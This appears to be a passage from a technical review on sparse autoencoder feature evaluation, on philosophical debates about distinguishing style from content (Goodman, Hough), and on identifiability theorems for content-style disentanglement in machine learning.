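### When the effect depends on the prompt

Even a feature with a clear role may have no fixed effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from one layer of Gemma-2-2B in many prompts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next words changed. These changes rarely shared a single direction. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction at that layer, but later layers can transform it differently in each prompt.

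In one of their tasks, each prompt sets up its own arbitrary code. For example, the answer to "produce" and "smell" might be "find", and the answer to "names" and "drop" might be "our". With a Top-K autoencoder, the team found nine features that were active in nearly all such prompts. Removing them cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The nine features are clearly important to the task, but the word they help produce changes with the prompt. A description such as "looks up the matching answer" could therefore be accurate without indicating which word steering the feature would promote.

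Hoang and colleagues contrast these features with ones tied to stored facts, such as the country a city is in. Removing the factual features had more orderly effects, but the effects usually still spanned several directions.

### Descriptions that models write and test

An autoencoder may have a million features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have automated describing them. One language model, the explainer, reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A judge, sometimes the same model, uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

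The score depends heavily on the choice of test passages. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. It is active on about one word in 10,000, so a random sample of passages may contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates would then get a perfect score, because the judge would always correctly predict that the feature is inactive. In their alternative, DAME, the judge ranks three passages that have low, medium and high activation. In a test with 80 artificial features, DAME always scored the correct description higher than one that swapped medium and high activation. Scoring the judge's predictions of active or inactive did so for at most 22 of the features.

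The evidence that these judges agree with people is mostly indirect. Tian and colleagues looked at features that scored badly but responded reliably to similar texts, and found that most seemed interpretable, so the score was probably too low. Zhang and Wang paired two explainers with two judges and found the same main pattern in every combination, which shows some agreement between models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder five times and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. In none of these checks did people predict a feature's activity from the same descriptions, so the checks don't measure how often judges agree with human readers. A judge could give the same scores every time and still accept descriptions that people would reject. Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Chanin, found that autoencoders with random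 features scored as well as trained ones, which is another reason for caution.

### Readable features and useful features

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering language models. They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They then steered with 100 features from each while the model followed everyday instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

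The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) when only about 50 features were active at a time, and it disappeared or seemed to reverse when several hundred were active. Language models judged both interpretability and steering, so some of the correlation could come from preferences that the judges share.

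Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best by measuring how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next word. Choosing features this way improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier method. Among these features, the correlation between interpretability and steering was roughly zero. The comparison is between whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether a particular interpretable feature will steer well.

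A feature that is easy to interpret can also fail to activate on much of the text its description covers. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then measured the share that also activated it, which they call the feature's sensitivity. In an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Such features are a small minority, but they matter when someone relies on a feature to detect every case. If a "harmful request" feature stays inactive for half of all harmful requests, its inactivity is poor evidence that a request is safe.

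The new texts could have failed to activate the features because they didn't resemble the originals, so human annotators compared a sample with the originals without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of real examples. The annotators judged the texts, not the automated descriptions, so their ratings support the sensitivity test but provide little evidence about the interpretability score.

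### Splitting, absorption and larger dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is its set of features. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they also tend to break general concepts into pieces. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this problem. In feature splitting, separate features for algebra, geometry and so on replace a single "mathematics" feature. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases where it applies. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that particular word carries the information instead.

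The penalty on activity encourages both splitting and absorption. Suppose representing "short" takes 3 units of "starts with S" and 4 units of everything else about the word, in two perpendicular directions. Two separate features incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature along the combined direction reproduces the same activations with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Top-K has a similar bias, because the combined feature uses one of the k places instead of two. When the combined feature represents "short", the general feature no longer responds to every word that starts with S. Jin and colleagues propose an additional penalty on similar features that share a concept across many texts, and report that it reduces splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction.

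Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive, as one would expect. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The true decline could differ, because the team had to exclude features that were rare or that stopped responding when the team shortened the examples. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

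*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) directly compared features with human labels, using image models. People had annotated photographs of birds for attributes such as breast pattern, and photographs of everyday scenes for the objects in them. For each label, the researchers looked for up to three features that together were active on the pictures with that label. Three features nearly always matched a label better than one did, as expected if splitting is common. A larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

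They also edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. With Top-K autoencoders trained on the birds, the match with human labels improved as dictionaries grew up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In the larger dictionaries, some features evidently responded to something that tends to accompany the labelled attribute, rather than to the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Because they changed the picture and observed the feature, their test shows what a feature detects, but not what steering it would do.

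### One set of features or many

Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same language model activations, differing only in their random start, shared about 30% of their features. If the model had a single correct list of concepts, the autoencoders should have found roughly the same features. Locatello and colleagues found a similar dependence on the random start in VAEs.

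A correct list may still exist, with each run finding a different part of it because the model represents more concepts than the dictionary can hold. But the runs may also divide the same material in different ways, as when one has a feature for mathematics and another has features for its branches. Zhang and Wang define the ideal as one feature per concept at a stated level of detail, which someone has to choose.

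They also found that the features that contribute most to a reconstruction are slightly harder to describe. They ranked features from more than 600 autoencoders by dominance, a feature's average share of all the activity on an input. The judge put all three passages in the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders, and an average that counts every feature equally would hide it. Dominant features were also more often redundant, and in the median autoencoder they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

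Near-duplicate features can have such different descriptions that someone who read only the descriptions would expect different effects. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 words and the second on 57, but they were active together on only 7. Yet they add similar directions to the activations. In 18 prompts where neither was active, adding either one usually raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim". Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

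### How far to trust the benchmarks

Researchers compare new autoencoders mainly with a set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin audited six of the tests and advises against using two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. The first removes the features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for the others. The second starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then removes the features for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

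When the perturbation test removed 50 features, five runs on the same autoencoder averaged a score of 0.094. The scores of two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as that average, before one run on each could reliably tell them apart. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

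Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them, so each autoencoder's true quality was known. At its usual setting, the perturbation score had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. On the bias test, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, the bias test's scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality.

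Both tests were meant to show the effects of intervening on a feature. Sparse probing, which only reads features, did much better. It measures how accurately a few features can identify a concept, and its correlation with true quality reached 0.87 on some tasks. A version that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test in the audit, but it still distinguished poorly between autoencoders of similar design. Chanin could not check automated interpretability scores against the truth in the same way because the artificial features have no meaning in words.

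## What the words style and content mean

Mueller and colleagues tested language models on sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Some of these are easy to sort into style and content. Putting "The scientist celebrates the findings" into the passive voice looks like a change of style, and moving from science to fantasy looks like a change of content. Sentiment is harder to sort because turning praise into criticism changes what the writer claims, yet researchers who build systems to rewrite text in another style often treat sentiment as a style. *Style Extraction on Text Embeddings Using VAE and Parallel Dataset* (2025) lists it alongside formality, politeness and genre.

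People commonly define content as what someone says and style as how they say it. Machine learning researchers still use this distinction. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews, defines style as the answer to "How is it being said?" Its stylistic features are those a writer could alter without fundamentally changing the core meaning.

### Whether anyone says the same thing twice

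This formula seems to require synonymy, since the "how" can vary on its own only if people can say the same thing in more than one way. The literary scholar Stephen Ullmann reached this conclusion in 1957, writing that synonymy "lies at the root of the whole problem of style". Hirsch (1975) also assumed that style needs different ways of saying exactly the same thing, and defended synonymy by arguing that a meaning can stay the same while its linguistic form varies.

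Graham Hough suggested in 1969 that each different way of saying something may say something different. In *The Notion of Style*, Hendricks compares "He consulted an ophthalmologist" with "He went to see an eye doctor". Both report the same event, but the first suggests a more educated speaker or a more formal occasion.

The same doubt applies to datasets built to hold content fixed. *An Evaluation of Disentangled Representation Learning for Texts* (Vishnubhotla, Hirst and Rudzicz, 2021) uses 88,000 restaurant descriptions, each generated from a short list of facts in one of five personalities. For an Indian restaurant with an average rating, the agreeable version mentions "a quite average rating" and the unconscientious one "a damn average rating". These count as the same content because the facts match, but someone choosing a restaurant might think they mean different things.

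If Hough is right and the formula needs exact synonymy, no two texts differ only in style, and the distinction between style and content seems to fail. In *The Status of Style*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1975) agrees that exact synonymy is suspect but denies that style needs it. What people say and how they say it only have to be able to vary separately. Perhaps no two people weigh exactly the same, but height and weight are still different properties because people of nearly equal weight can differ greatly in height. Similarly, writers can say nearly the same thing in very different ways, or very different things in much the same way.

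This also fits how critics work. Hendricks points out that Hemingway and Faulkner never wrote synonymous passages, so comparing their styles can't depend on finding any. In musical performance, however, the score of a Mozart concerto stays the same while Ashkenazy, Brendel and Serkin each play it in their own way. The formula works best where something like a score exists in advance.

Goodman's condition is weaker than statistical independence. If a writer uses longer words when writing about law than about cooking, vocabulary and subject are correlated in their work, but they may still be able to write about law in short words.

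### When the subject is part of the style

Goodman then argues that the formula is wrong even without the demand for synonymy. One of his premises is that many works, such as buildings, abstract paintings and most pieces of music, have a style but no subject. Style therefore can't always be a way of saying something, and defining it as whatever is not content doesn't help for these works.

Another premise is that the choice of subject can itself be stylistic. Suppose two historians write about the same period with the same vocabulary and rhythm, but one writes in terms of military conflicts and the other in terms of social changes. Goodman considers this as much a difference of literary style as a difference in wording would be. In *Artistic style*, an article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson (1998) agrees that an artist's choice of subject may be a significant feature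 of style. Robinson traces the habit of identifying style with form to antiquity, when style was a concept in rhetoric that referred to diction and syntax.

The example of the historian raises a puzzle. If style is the way something is said, and what is said can be part of the style, then what is said is part of the way it is said. Goodman answers that writing about battles is a way of writing about the Renaissance, not a way of writing about battles.

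A defender of the formula can rescue it the same way, by describing the "what" more abstractly than the "how". The "what" is then a history of the Renaissance, and the "how" includes both the battles and the long sentences. This works, but the boundary between style and content now depends on the level of description. In a book about a single battle, for example, the battle is the "what" again.

Goodman does not think that every difference in subject is a difference in style. When the military historian turns to another century, nearly everything he says changes, but his style may not. Nor do two texts differ in style merely because they contain different words. Both what a writer says and how the writer says it therefore have some features that belong to style and some that don't:

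| | Part of the style | Not part of the style |
|---|---|---|
| What the historian says | A constant preference for battles | The date of one battle |
| How the historian says it | A preference for Latinate words | The exact words of one sentence |

Goodman concludes that style includes some features of form and some features of content, but not all of either. That is awkward for a model with one block of latents for content and another for style. A historian's preference for writing about battles belongs in the style block if the aim is to imitate the historian, but in the content block if the aim is to rewrite the history in someone else's prose.

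### Style as a signature

Goodman defines a stylistic feature as one that is characteristic of an author, period, place or school and is also part of how the work functions as a symbol, that is, of what it says, exemplifies or expresses. A work exemplifies a property when it has the property and shows it as a sample does. A tailor's swatch, for example, exemplifies its colour and weave but not its size or shape. To express a property is to show one that the work has only metaphorically, such as a poem's gloom.

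Because its features must be characteristic, a style helps people tell who made a work, and when and where, much as a signature does. The requirement about symbols excludes other clues to origin, such as a label on the picture, the chemistry of the paint or an actual signature. A feature can meet both requirements without the artist having chosen it or being aware of it.

Goodman tests the definition on a novelist who unusually often starts the second word of a sentence with a consonant. This habit could identify the author, and being statistical doesn't disqualify it, since the frequency of rhyme is statistical too. He still excludes it from style because the novels don't exemplify it, just as a swatch doesn't exemplify its own size. He admits that it is often hard to determine what a work exemplifies, but replies that it is often hard to determine what a work says, too. This is a fair defence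 of the distinction, but it doesn't provide a test. *CoCoNUTS* instead includes the frequencies of word sequences in style, as part of an author's "statistical signature". These frequencies can help a program identify an author even if readers can't perceive them.

The definition may also be too broad. Goodman allows that natural events can function as symbols, so a sunrise that expresses the suddenness of thunder could be "in Mandalay style". Many people would say that a sunrise has no style. He suggests restricting the word to works, performances and objects of art in his essay, but the idea of symbolic functioning does not require that limit.

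Other philosophers object that he leaves out the artist's mind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Wollheim held that historians invent general categories, such as the Baroque, to suit their own purposes, while an individual artist's style is psychologically real. Tolstoy is a problem for the simplest theory of this kind, that style expresses the artist's personality. *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* (Hopkins and Riggle, 2021) repeats the observation that he was arguably "querulous and intolerant", although the personality expressed in *Anna Karenina* is compassionate. The paper proposes that individual style expresses the ideals an artist has for the work, such as boldness or calm. Michel Foucault, by contrast, treated a unified style as a principle that readers use to assign texts to an author. These theories disagree about whether artists, historians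 or readers determine what counts as style.

### Four meanings in machine learning

In machine learning, "style" has at least four meanings, one of which is whatever is irrelevant to a task. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to train image models. Researchers make two altered copies of a picture, for instance by rotating it or distorting its colours, and train the model to give both copies the same representation. The properties that the alterations change are treated as style, and the rest as content. Whoever picks the alterations therefore decides what counts as style, usually with a task in mind. Eastwood and colleagues warn that "one task's style may be another's content". Their own method keeps each alterable property in a separate part of the representation instead of discarding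 it, so later users can decide which properties are style for their task.

Style can also mean whatever differs between two collections of data, or domains. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, describe systems that treat styles as languages and learn to translate between them, for example from modern English into Shakespeare's English. The choice of dataset then determines what counts as style. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov ask whether any two collections with matching meanings would define a pair of styles, even "narcissistic" and "academic". The problem is worse when the meanings don't match. If one collection reviewed restaurants and the other hotels, a system could learn to treat "waiter" and "lobby" as matters of style.

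In a third meaning, style is an attribute that someone has labelled, such as formality. According to the review *Text Style Transfer* (2020), researchers often define style by the labels in particular datasets, which tend to be ones that neural networks can model fairly easily. When annotators supply the labels, the line between style and content depends on how a community of readers uses words like "formal". Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that some researchers count any factor they can manipulate as style, including topic, while others insist that the rewritten text must paraphrase the original. In the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied, content is "not-style", so deciding what counts as style also decides what counts as content.

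Finally, style can mean an author's habits, which is close to Goodman's idea of a signature. Authorship is usually a matter of fact, but style still has to be separated from content, because authors have favourite topics and a program can identify them by topic alone. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent this. The model receives two texts by one author from different conversations, and a third text by someone else from the same conversation as the first. It has to match the two texts by the same author, even though the first and third share a topic.

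This method removes the topic of the conversation but not necessarily the author's preoccupations. If Goodman's historian brings up battles while discussing both gardening and cookery, the battles still help to identify him, as Goodman would want. Masking the content words, another technique, would hide the battles. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether a text's style and content can be disentangled. An author may also have more than one set of habits, and *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) models each author as a mixture of styles.

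Sometimes a single judge decides what counts as style. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether two content representations "express the same core content, regardless of stylistic differences". To answer, the judge first has to decide which differences are stylistic.

The four meanings give different verdicts on the same cases:

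| | Irrelevant to the task | Differs between domains | Labelled attribute | Author's habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or blame in a review | Style for identifying the product, content for predicting the rating | Style if one collection is favourable and the other is not | Style if the label is sentiment | Style if the reviewer is habitually harsh or kind |
| Bar on a seven | Style for reading the number, content for identifying the writer | Style if people bar their sevens in only one of the collections | Style if the labels record bars | Style if the writer usually adds one |
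| Colour of fruit | Style for telling apples from bananas, content for judging ripeness | Style if the collections differ in lighting | Style if the label is colour | Style if a painter has a preferred palette |
| Timbre of a melody | Style for naming the tune, content for naming the instrument | Style if each collection uses one instrument | Style if the label is the instrument | Style if the player has a distinctive tone |

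### A bad review made good

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov compare "this place has great candy" with "this place has awful candy". Most people would say that the sentences have the same style and different meanings. Someone who treats sentiment as style has to say that they share the content "this place has candy" and differ only in style, which is "great" or "awful". Some systems assume that each word carries either style or content but not both, according to a later overview also called *Text Style Transfer* (2024). By that reasoning, "this place has cotton candy" could have the same content as "this place has great candy", with a neutral style.

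Tikhonov and Yamshchikov propose that a style must let people assign a text to some category, and that writers must be able to express any meaning in any style. Sentiment fails the second requirement, because a sincerely positive sentence can't convey that the candy is awful. They recommend calling work that changes a text's sentiment "sentiment transfer", a sensible label for a useful task. But the second requirement also excludes the historian's preference for battles, since nobody can give a full account of Renaissance painting by writing only about battles. The requirement works better as a rule for systems that paraphrase than as a general definition of style.

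A review's tone can change while its verdict stays the same. "The soup was a disgrace" and "I'm afraid the soup was not very good" are both negative, but the second is gentler. *CoCoNUTS* counts a critical tone as style, which seems reasonable when the verdict doesn't change. For Goodman, even the verdict could be part of the style if the reviewer were known for condemning everything, but a single negative review would not be enough.

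### The barred seven

In models trained with digit labels, style usually means whatever the label leaves out, as in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014). For example, some people write a seven with a short bar across its stem, and the bar would count as style. Yet the bar can help a reader tell a seven from a one, so a feature that counts as style can also be evidence for the label.

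The bar also doesn't apply to other digits, unlike slant or thickness. Features specific to one digit are common in handwriting. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (2020) trained a model on handwritten digits with the class given, and found one remaining latent for the top left stroke of a 4 and another for the bottom right stroke of a 2. Calling these latents "style" is harmless if the word means only "not the class", but they can't be transferred between digits as slant can, because an 8 has no stroke that matches the top left stroke of a 4.

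This is a problem for methods that rely on style being common to everything one person writes. In 1985 Douglas Hofstadter asked whether all A's share an "A"-ness and whether all the letters in a font share a spirit. Haraguchi, Shimoda and colleagues (2024), in *Total Disentanglement of Font Images into Style and Character Class Features*, arranged capital letters in a grid, with letters along one axis and fonts along the other. They trained a network to find one feature that each letter keeps across fonts and another that each font keeps across letters, and to redraw each image from the two.

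In a similar grid of digits by writers, the bar across a seven would not appear in all sevens or in all of one writer's digits. The writer's code could include the habit of barring sevens, and the decoder could use that information only when drawing a seven. But an encoder given only the writer's 3 would have no direct evidence of the habit, so it couldn't reliably produce the same style code from every digit. If the writer bars only some sevens, the digit and writer together don't determine whether a particular seven has a bar. *Disentangling Style and Content in Anime Illustrations* (2019), which also tests its method on handwritten digits, uses a separate part of the code for variation among one writer's examples of the same digit.

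Haraguchi and colleagues consider their results evidence that "A"-ness exists as a Platonic idea. But the network was trained with letter labels, so the experiment shows that images people call "A" have something in common that a network can learn, not that the category would exist without those people.

### The colour of fruit

Eastwood and colleagues note that ignoring colour can help a model classify objects but make it worse at distinguishing similar species. Without colour, a model can usually tell a banana from an apple, but it has difficulty telling a lemon from a lime. If training includes random colour distortion, a lemon may turn green, and the model has to give it the same content code as the yellow original. The distortion makes colour part of the style for both fruits, although a shopper would consider it a defining feature of a lime.

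The colour of an object in a photograph can also have different causes. A banana may look green because it is unripe or because of the lighting, and a label that records only the colour would not separate the two. If two sets of photographs differ only in their lighting, then under the domain meaning of style, the effect of the light is style and ripeness is content.

### The timbre of a melody

Most people recognise a tune whether a violin or a flute plays it, so pitch seems to be the content and timbre the style. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this division. The first is that content matters more for communication, since a wrong note can ruin a sung performance while a different singing style usually does little harm. The second is that content changes often within a recording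 and comes from a vocabulary that all the recordings share, while style stays fairly steady within a recording and differs more between recordings. The researchers train their model to follow this statistical pattern, so it needs no labels for content or style.

The rule's result depends on how the dataset groups sounds into samples. Wu and colleagues used 12 instruments, each playing the same 12 pitches. When each sample contains one instrument playing many notes, pitch is the content. Regrouping the same notes so that each sample contains one pitch played by many instruments would make timbre the content and pitch the style.

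The argument from communication doesn't always favour pitch either. In spoken English, the vowels of "bit" and "bat" differ largely in timbre, and a speaker can say either word at almost any pitch. Even in music, the answer depends on whose style we mean. The notes of a Mozart concerto are fixed content for the pianist, whose style lies in how they sound, but the choice of notes is a large part of the style for someone comparing Mozart with Beethoven.

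## Formal methods for separating style from content

Whether a concerto's notes are content or style depends on which recordings one compares. Formal work builds this into its definitions. It compares pairs or groups of data, and what counts as content depends on what stays the same and what changes between them. Nearly all such work uses the same two-block model:

x = f(c, s)

In the model x = f(c, s), x is an input such as a picture, c is a list of numbers for the content, s is a list of numbers for the style, and f is the process that produces the picture from both. The model usually requires f to be smooth and invertible, so that each picture has only one possible content and style. The rotating square in dSprites violates this requirement, because a quarter turn leaves the picture unchanged.

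Early models of handwritten digits often separated style from content, but nothing guaranteed that they would. *Rethinking Style and Content Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that the separation depended on both the VAE's training objective and side effects of how the networks were trained. Later researchers looked for conditions that guarantee separation.

### Two altered copies of one picture

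von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied why training on altered copies works. In the two-block model, the original is f(c, s) and a randomly cropped or recoloured copy is f(c, s̃), with the same content and a partly new style. An encoder g then learns to minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average difference between the codes of the two pictures. An encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same code, so the second term rewards entropy, which is highest when the codes spread evenly over the available range.

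The proof has three steps:

1. At least one encoder reaches the lowest possible loss. It computes the content and stretches it to fill the range evenly. The content is the same in both pictures, so the disagreement is zero, and the even spread gives the highest entropy.
2. Any other encoder with the same loss must also have zero disagreement. If its code depended on style anywhere, some alterations would change the code. Those alterations occur with positive probability, so the average disagreement would be above zero. The code therefore depends on content alone.
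3. A smooth code that depends on content alone and fills the whole range evenly can't give two different contents the same value. So no content is lost.

The result is a code ĉ = h(c) for some invertible map h. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this block-identifiability, meaning that the code contains all the information about content and nothing else. They prove the same for a generative model fitted to the pairs, and for an invertible encoder, which needs no reward for entropy. The version with entropy helps explain why contrastive learning works. Contrastive learning pulls together the codes of copies of one picture and pushes apart those of different pictures, and with enough pictures it approximately minimises the loss above.

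In plain words, the theorem assumes that:

- a picture fully determines its content and style;
- the alterations never change the content;
- every style property changes in some of the pairs, and can move to any nearby value;
- practically every combination of content and style can occur;
- the researcher knows how many numbers the content needs.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Earlier theorems usually assumed that content and style are independent, but this one allows content to influence style, as long as changing the style leaves the content alone. An altered copy of a picture is then a counterfactual version of it, showing how it would have looked with a different style but the same content.

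The team tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables, and measured how well a regressor could predict each block from the learned code. Content scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four settings, where 1 is perfect. Style scored 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. The 0.80 isn't necessarily a failure, because a code containing only content can still predict a style that depends on content. But style also scored 0.37 when the variables within each block were correlated and the two blocks were independent of each other. Content can't explain that score, so the code must have contained some information about style.

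The size of the code also affects what it stores. If the code has too few dimensions, it stores a mixture of only part of the content. If it has too many, the extra dimensions store style, because that raises the code's entropy.

### Recolouring and cropping

Suppose each picture shows a square or a heart in one of four colours at one of 16 positions, with every combination equally likely. The learner looks for the most varied code that is always the same for two altered copies of a picture. If the copies differ from the original only in colour, and each copy's colour is chosen at random, the two colours will differ in three pairs out of four on average, so the code can't include colour. It can include shape and position, which take 1 + 4 = 5 bits.

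If the program instead crops each copy at random, and this only moves the shape within the frame, position becomes style. Both copies have the same colour, and a code without colour would have two fewer bits of variety, so the best code has to include it.

| Alteration | Content | Style | Bits of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | Shape, position | Colour | 5 |
| Cropping | Shape, colour | Position | 3 |
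| Both | Shape | Colour, position | 1 |

All three rows use the same original pictures. The theorem is about continuous variables, but the same reasoning applies here. It guarantees that the learner recovers whichever division the alterations have already made.

von Kügelgen and colleagues ran a realistic version of this experiment with rendered scenes. Each scene shows one of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight. The table gives the scores for predicting each property from the learned code. For the kind of object, guessing would score about 0.14.

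| Alteration | Kind of object | Object hue | Background hue | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The results for colour match the worked example. Distorting the colours removes the background's hue from the code, while cropping alone preserves it perfectly. Large crops also preserve the object's hue, but small ones do not because they often miss the object.

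The kind of object, such as a hare or a teapot, should count as content in every row because none of these alterations changes it. With small crops alone, however, the code recorded the background's hue and nothing useful about the object. When the researchers changed the hues or positions in the rendering program instead of editing the finished image, the code identified the object perfectly. Editing an image can introduce variation that the two-block model leaves out. Colour distortion, for example, produces rich mixtures of colours, while the colours in the scenes vary only in hue.

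The researchers conclude that cropping and colour distortion together leave the kind of object as the only content. The spotlight's position is an exception. It is independent of the object, yet it scores 0.93 after small crops and colour distortion, probably because the shading in a cropped picture still shows the spotlight's direction.

### Why matching distributions is not enough

A program can pair a photograph with altered copies of it, but a photograph of a cat has no matching photograph of a dog. Researchers often have only unpaired examples from separate domains, such as handwritten and printed digits. They usually learn a translation whose output has the same distribution as the target domain.

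Suppose a single number describes each handwritten digit and follows a bell curve centred on 5, so that a 2 lies at 2 and an 8 at 8. The correct translation turns a handwritten 2 into a printed 2. Another translation first replaces x with 10 − x, so it prints an 8 for every 2 and a 2 for every 8. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the output still contains every digit in the right proportion. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, give a similar example and note that, under mild conditions, every continuous distribution can be reshuffled in this way. The same difficulty arises in the impossibility theorem, where a rotation leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged.

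One remedy is to match several parts of the distribution separately. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on a proof that as few as two groups can be enough. If labels mark each digit as below or above 5, the flip is ruled out because it would send the low group to the high one. But matching by group requires a label for every example.

Shrestha and colleagues' method needs only one correctly matched pair. In the example, the flip moves everything except the exact centre, so a single pair linking a handwritten 2 to a printed 2 rules it out. With many variables, the method also requires each source feature to affect only some of the target features, in a pattern different from that of the other source features. Among the translations that match the distribution, the method selects the one with the fewest such influences. This leaves a limited number of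 ways to reorder or reshape the variables, and a randomly chosen pair eliminates the wrong ones with probability one. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the researchers say that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results.

### Independence and sparse influence

A model can translate between domains without storing content and style separately. To recover both from unpaired domains, researchers usually assume that content has the same distribution in every domain while style does not.

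Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, also assume that the content block is independent of the style block. Any handwriting can then go with any digit, but properties within a block may still be correlated. Their learner makes the distribution of the content code the same in every domain. If the styles differ enough between domains, a content code that depended on style would violate this constraint because its distribution would differ between domains. The learner also makes the style code independent of the content code, which prevents the style code from containing the content as well.

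Earlier theorems of this type needed at least 2d + 1 domains for a style described by d numbers, or 21 domains for a style described by ten. Shrestha and Fu need only two, and they don't require knowing the size of each block. If the style code is too large, a learner could satisfy both requirements trivially by making the content code constant and putting everything in the style code. Choosing the style code that uses the fewest numbers prevents this.

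Style and content are often not independent in text. Praise for food, for example, tends to use words like "tasty", while praise for films tends to use words like "thrilling". *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Yan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows style to depend on content and instead assumes that style has a narrower influence. Tense, for example, mainly affects the verbs, while the topic affects most of the sentence. If every style variable affects fewer parts of the text's numerical representation than every content variable does, a learner can recover the content by matching the distribution of the texts while keeping the influence of style as narrow as possible. Recovering style also requires that no style variable's influence lies wholly within a content variable's, or vice versa.

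In their running example, the steak is content and "delicious" is style. This division assumes that sentiment is style, which is disputed.

### Perpendicular directions

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* replaces both assumptions with a geometric one. It assumes that a small change in content and a small change in style move a picture in perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values.

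Suppose that in a picture with two pixels, a small increase in content brightens both pixels equally, in the direction (1, 1), and a small increase in style brightens the first and darkens the second by the same amount, in the direction (1, −1). Content and style each affect both pixels, so sparse influence fails, but their directions are perpendicular because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Content and style may also be correlated, since perpendicularity concerns how the picture responds to a change in each, not how often particular combinations occur.

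According to the theorem, matching the distributions across domains is enough to recover the content up to an invertible map if the domains' styles vary sufficiently. Adding perpendicularity also recovers the style up to an invertible map, provided that each style variable has its own effect on the picture.

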